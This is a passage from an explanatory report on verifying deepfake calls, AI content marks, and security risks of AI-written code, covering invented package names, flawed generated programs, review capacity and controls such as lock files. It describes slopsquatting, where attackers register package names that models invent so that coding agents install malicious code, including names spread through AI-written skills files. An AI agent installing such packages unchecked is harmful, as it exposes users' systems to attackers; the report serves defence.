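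A duty to mark AI output would probably not have helped, because the criminals could choose software that didn't comply. A good forensic detector might have raised an alarm if it had worked on live video and someone had been running it. The check that exposed the fraud needed no technology, and it would have saved the money if the employee had made it before the first transfer. A firm can require anyone who receives an unusual payment request to hang up and call back on a number already on file, so that verification doesn't depend on the caller's face or voice.

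Asking a question that only the real person could answer can also expose an impersonator. In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received calls from someone convincingly imitating the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

When Maria gets a supplier's email with new bank details, her best protection is a callback, whether a person or a model wrote the email. A callback takes a minute and will keep working however good deepfakes become. But it depends on an existing relationship, so it doesn't help a voter who comes across a video of a candidate taking a bribe.

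### Determined attackers or ordinary viewers

Much of the dispute over marking comes from disagreement about its purpose. Marks look inadequate to people who expect them to stop fraudsters and propagandists, since a capable attacker can remove a mark, forge one or use a model that doesn't add them. But if the aim is to tell ordinary viewers what they are looking at, supporters can argue that most people who generate pictures don't want to deceive anyone and will leave the marks alone. The code tries to serve both aims by asking companies to test their marks against ordinary cropping and compression as well as deliberate attacks.

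An invented example shows why the two sides can read the same figures differently. Suppose a website shows 1,000 real photographs and 1,000 AI-generated pictures, and 50 of the AI-generated pictures come from deceivers who remove the mark. Before marking, half of all the pictures were AI-generated. Afterwards, only 50 of the 1,050 unmarked pictures are, or about 5%, so viewers can judge much better whether a picture is real. But the share of deceptive pictures among the unmarked ones has risen from 2.5% to about 5%, and viewers who have learned to trust anything without a mark will be easier to fool. Marks would then help the deceivers slightly, unless the website also explained that an unmarked picture may still be AI-generated.

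Honest users may also have a reason to remove marks, contrary to what the example assumes. According to Uuk, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge pointed Politico to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know that AI made it. If that is right, even an honest advertiser has a reason to remove the label, and a screenshot is enough to remove a credential. So even the modest aim of informing ordinary viewers depends on watermarks that survive casual handling, and on platforms that check for them and show people the results.

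## AI-written code as a security risk

The most important question about AI-written code is whether it is safe to run. A picture of a kitchen that nobody ever built can mislead a customer, but code acts as soon as a computer runs it. Suppose Maria has a coding agent build an enquiry form for the firm's website. Once online, the form accepts whatever visitors type and stores it in the same database as the client list, so a flaw in the code could let a stranger read that list. A mark showing that an AI wrote the form wouldn't show whether it had such a flaw, which would be just as dangerous in code that a person wrote.

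Trying out the form won't settle this. It may accept every honest enquiry and still fail when someone types something its author didn't expect.

### How generated code goes wrong

Models learn to program largely from public code, which is full of shortcuts. Many programs, for instance, keep a log with one line per event. If a program copies a visitor's message into the log unchanged, the visitor can include a line break to make the rest of the message look like a genuine entry. Removing line breaks first prevents this. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven companies and found that nearly all of them usually left this step out. Because the companies trained their models independently, the paper calls the omission a blind spot of the whole field.

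The tools a model works with can make such omissions more or less likely. A program that checks a signed login token should specify which signing method it accepts. When the 32 models wrote programs for this task, 73% of the working Go programs failed a security test, compared with 4% of the working Python programs. The Python library requires a program to specify a method before it can read a token, so the models almost always specified one.

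Models also invent packages, the ready-made components that most programs depend on. The command to install an invented package usually fails because nobody has registered its name. But anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript, and neither reviews first-time uploads. In an attack known as slopsquatting, an attacker registers the invented name so that the same command installs the attacker's code, which can run during installation.

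A model's output can create a similar risk even when nobody asked it for code. Maria reads her morning summary in a web browser, which treats some text as commands. If the application puts the summary into the page unchanged, a script that the model copied from a stranger's email could run with Maria's login. The application should convert special characters so that the browser displays them as text. When it sends model output to a database, it should use a parameterised query. When it sends output to the operating system's command line, or shell, it should use a fixed program name and pass the arguments as a separate list.

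These fixes assume the model supplies only a value, such as a customer's name. If Maria asks which customers haven't paid, the assistant may write the entire database command, which leaves no fixed part to protect. The application then has to restrict what any command can do, for example by running it from an account that can only read the invoices.

### Invented package names

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study to measure how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. It checked the packages recommended in 576,000 answers to programming questions, generated by 16 models, against the registries' lists. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% named a package that didn't exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

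An attacker gains little from a package name that a model invents only once. Spracklen and colleagues therefore took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five newer models the same questions, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2. They invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, so the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared, at least among leading ones. Of the 2,282 distinct invented names, 104 came from all five models. These were less than 5% of the names but 42% of all mentions of invented packages. An attacker who registers a few of them could reach users of several companies' models. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) suggested that newer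 models mostly make one-off mistakes, but its sample of 403 modules was probably too small to reveal a shared set of names.

Attackers have been slow to exploit these names. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 names had been registered, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so the other registrations may be harmless. However, the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Churilov tested models that could not access the registries, and an agent that looks up a package before recommending it might do better.

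Agents can also pass invented package names to each other. In January 2026, a researcher at the security firm Aikido registered a package name that a model had apparently made by combining the names of two real packages. The name first appeared in a collection of 47 AI-written "skills", or instruction files for coding agents. According to TechTarget's *Slopsquatting explained*, it had spread to 237 code repositories, and agents were trying to install the package every day. If a criminal had registered the name first, those agents would have installed the criminal's code.

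### How often the code is unsafe

De Moura and colleagues ran each program through ordinary tests and then against an input designed to exploit a particular weakness. If a model writes n programs, of which p work and b both work and withstand the attack, the share that works but is unsafe is

(p − b) / n.

One study collected 380,800 programs from seven families of AI models. For the newest flagship in each family, the share of all programs that worked but were unsafe ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. About 94% of Gemini's programs worked, so roughly three in ten of its working programs were unsafe. Every family now produces more safe, working code than its first tested version did, but all of them still produce some working code that is unsafe.

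Upgrading to a newer model can also bring back old faults. Code written by some of the newest flagship models treats a visitor's search term as a pattern to match, while code from earlier versions searched for the plain text. A visitor can then submit a pattern that keeps the server busy for a very long time. De Moura and colleagues advise developers to rerun their security checks whenever they change models.

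Every task in the test involved an operation that is easy to get wrong, and the prompts didn't ask for secure code, so the figures of 13 to 28% can't be applied to all AI-written programs. According to *SecureForge* (2026), more than 13% of the code from leading models was vulnerable even when the prompt asked for secure code and included the guidelines for the check. Instructions optimised by the researchers' software reduced the vulnerability rate by up to 48%.

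Other studies give very different rates, largely because they examine different code. *Broken by Default* (2026) used mathematical checks on tasks where mistakes were likely, and found flaws in 55.8% of outputs from seven mostly older or smaller models. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) scanned 7,703 public files whose developers credited an AI tool, and found an identifiable weakness in 12.1%. Many of those files contained documentation, which offers few opportunities for such flaws.

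### Comparison with human programmers

A fair comparison of AI and human code needs both to be written for the same task. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, took human-written functions from public repositories and gave their descriptions to three families of AI model, producing 787,562 matched pairs of human and AI code. The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones, probably because they often left out error handling and input checks. In Python and Java, the AI code had more security findings, and more severe ones. In C, where programmers manage memory by hand, the human code had more of the serious memory errors.

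*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2026) examined code that had made it into real projects, since developers don't usually publish a model's first attempt. It used developers' comments to identify AI-written code, then compared that code with code of similar length written in the same project before the project's first known use of AI. An automated scanner raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were nearly equal, at 0.514 for AI code and 0.52 for human code.

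The two studies are compatible if developers reject or fix the worst AI suggestions. But developers who credit an AI in a comment may also be unusually careful, and Mao and colleagues' data end in 2025. Their scanner, CodeQL, can also miss many weaknesses. De Moura and colleagues cite an earlier test in which CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18% of samples, while people found it in 74%.

Even if AI-written code has the same number of flaws per line as human-written code, a company will have more flaws in total if AI leads it to write more code. A company that publishes three times as much code at the same flaw rate has three times as many flaws to find.

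### Whether review can keep up

Pessimists think that people can't review code as fast as AI writes it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) supports this view with data from 224 organisations on pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, but the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. They also reviewed code less closely. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes.

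Optimists reply that AI can also review generated code and search old code for flaws that people missed. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) calls vulnerabilities a systematic failure of AI-written code, but accepts that models are increasingly able to find exploitable flaws in human code and expects the same for generated code. Models can sometimes detect their own mistakes. In Spracklen and colleagues' study, three of four models could distinguish invented packages from real ones more than 75% of the time, including packages they had invented themselves.

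*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked for output to double with AI. The table shows how their work changed.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a person | About 39% | About 21% |
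| Share reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change didn't rise. If AI had added many obvious faults to the product and reviewers had missed them, developers would probably have had to undo more work, so this is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

It is much weaker evidence about security. Developers revert a change when they notice that it has broken something, but Maria's enquiry form could expose her client list for years while working perfectly. Even if somebody finds the flaw, they may fix the faulty line instead of reverting the whole change. Less human review could also mean that fewer faults are found. He and colleagues acknowledge that counting reversions misses many defects and incidents.

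They found no sign of extra bug fixes after AI-written changes, but their 14-day follow-up may also have been too short. Mao and colleagues found little difference after 7 days, but after 30 and 90 days AI-written code had needed more follow-up work, concentrated in a minority of cases.

A simple calculation shows what the optimists would have to demonstrate. Suppose that the amount of new code grows by a factor V, with the same number of flaws per line. If review used to catch a share r of the flaws, the number that get through stays constant only if the new share r′ satisfies

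V(1 − r′) = 1 − r.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. If its reviewers used to catch half of all flaws, the new mix of human and AI reviewers would have to catch 84% to keep the number of missed flaws from rising. They would have to catch even more because the typical pull request also became longer. The study did not measure what share of flaws reviewers caught before or after the increase. To measure this, a company could add known flaws to a sample of changes, count how many its reviewers catch, and remove the rest before release.

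### Controls on generated code

The most direct control on invented packages is a fixed dependency list, also called a lock file. It records the exact version and checksum of every package a project may use, and the installer can refuse anything else. A coding agent may propose a new package, but someone has to approve it before it is added. Spracklen and colleagues point out that checking whether a package exists is not enough, because an invented name passes that check as soon as an attacker registers it.

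Better models and tools can reduce the number of package names that need approval. *PackMonitor* (2026) checks package names while the model is writing them. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), supplying retrieved information about packages cut the average rate of invented Python packages across eight models from 24.7% to 11.5%. Spracklen and colleagues retrained one model and cut its rate from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the share of programming problems it solved fell from 51% to 25%.

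Automated analysis can examine every change. A static analyser searches the code for known bad patterns without running it, while a dynamic test runs the program on hostile input. The dynamic test gives stronger evidence of a flaw because the program has failed, but somebody has to think of the right input. A developer should use both, along with an AI reviewer, ideally one from a different company than the model that wrote the code. Even then, both models may miss the same kinds of flaw, such as the one involving log entries. People should review the changes that could do the most harm, such as those that handle logins or payments.

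Developers should test new code and packages in a sandbox that has no passwords, customer data or open internet access, which limits the damage during testing. This protects the developer much more than the customer. Once Maria's form goes live, it needs access to the real database, so its account should be able to add enquiries but not read the client list.

When a build server assembles a program, it can create a signed record of the source code, packages and tools it used. A customer's software can then reject a program that doesn't come from the reviewed source, though the signature doesn't prove that the code is safe. If a package later turns out to be malicious, the developer can search the records for every product that contains it. If the records also name the model that wrote each part of the code, and a model turns out to have a recurring fault, the developer knows which code to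 check first.
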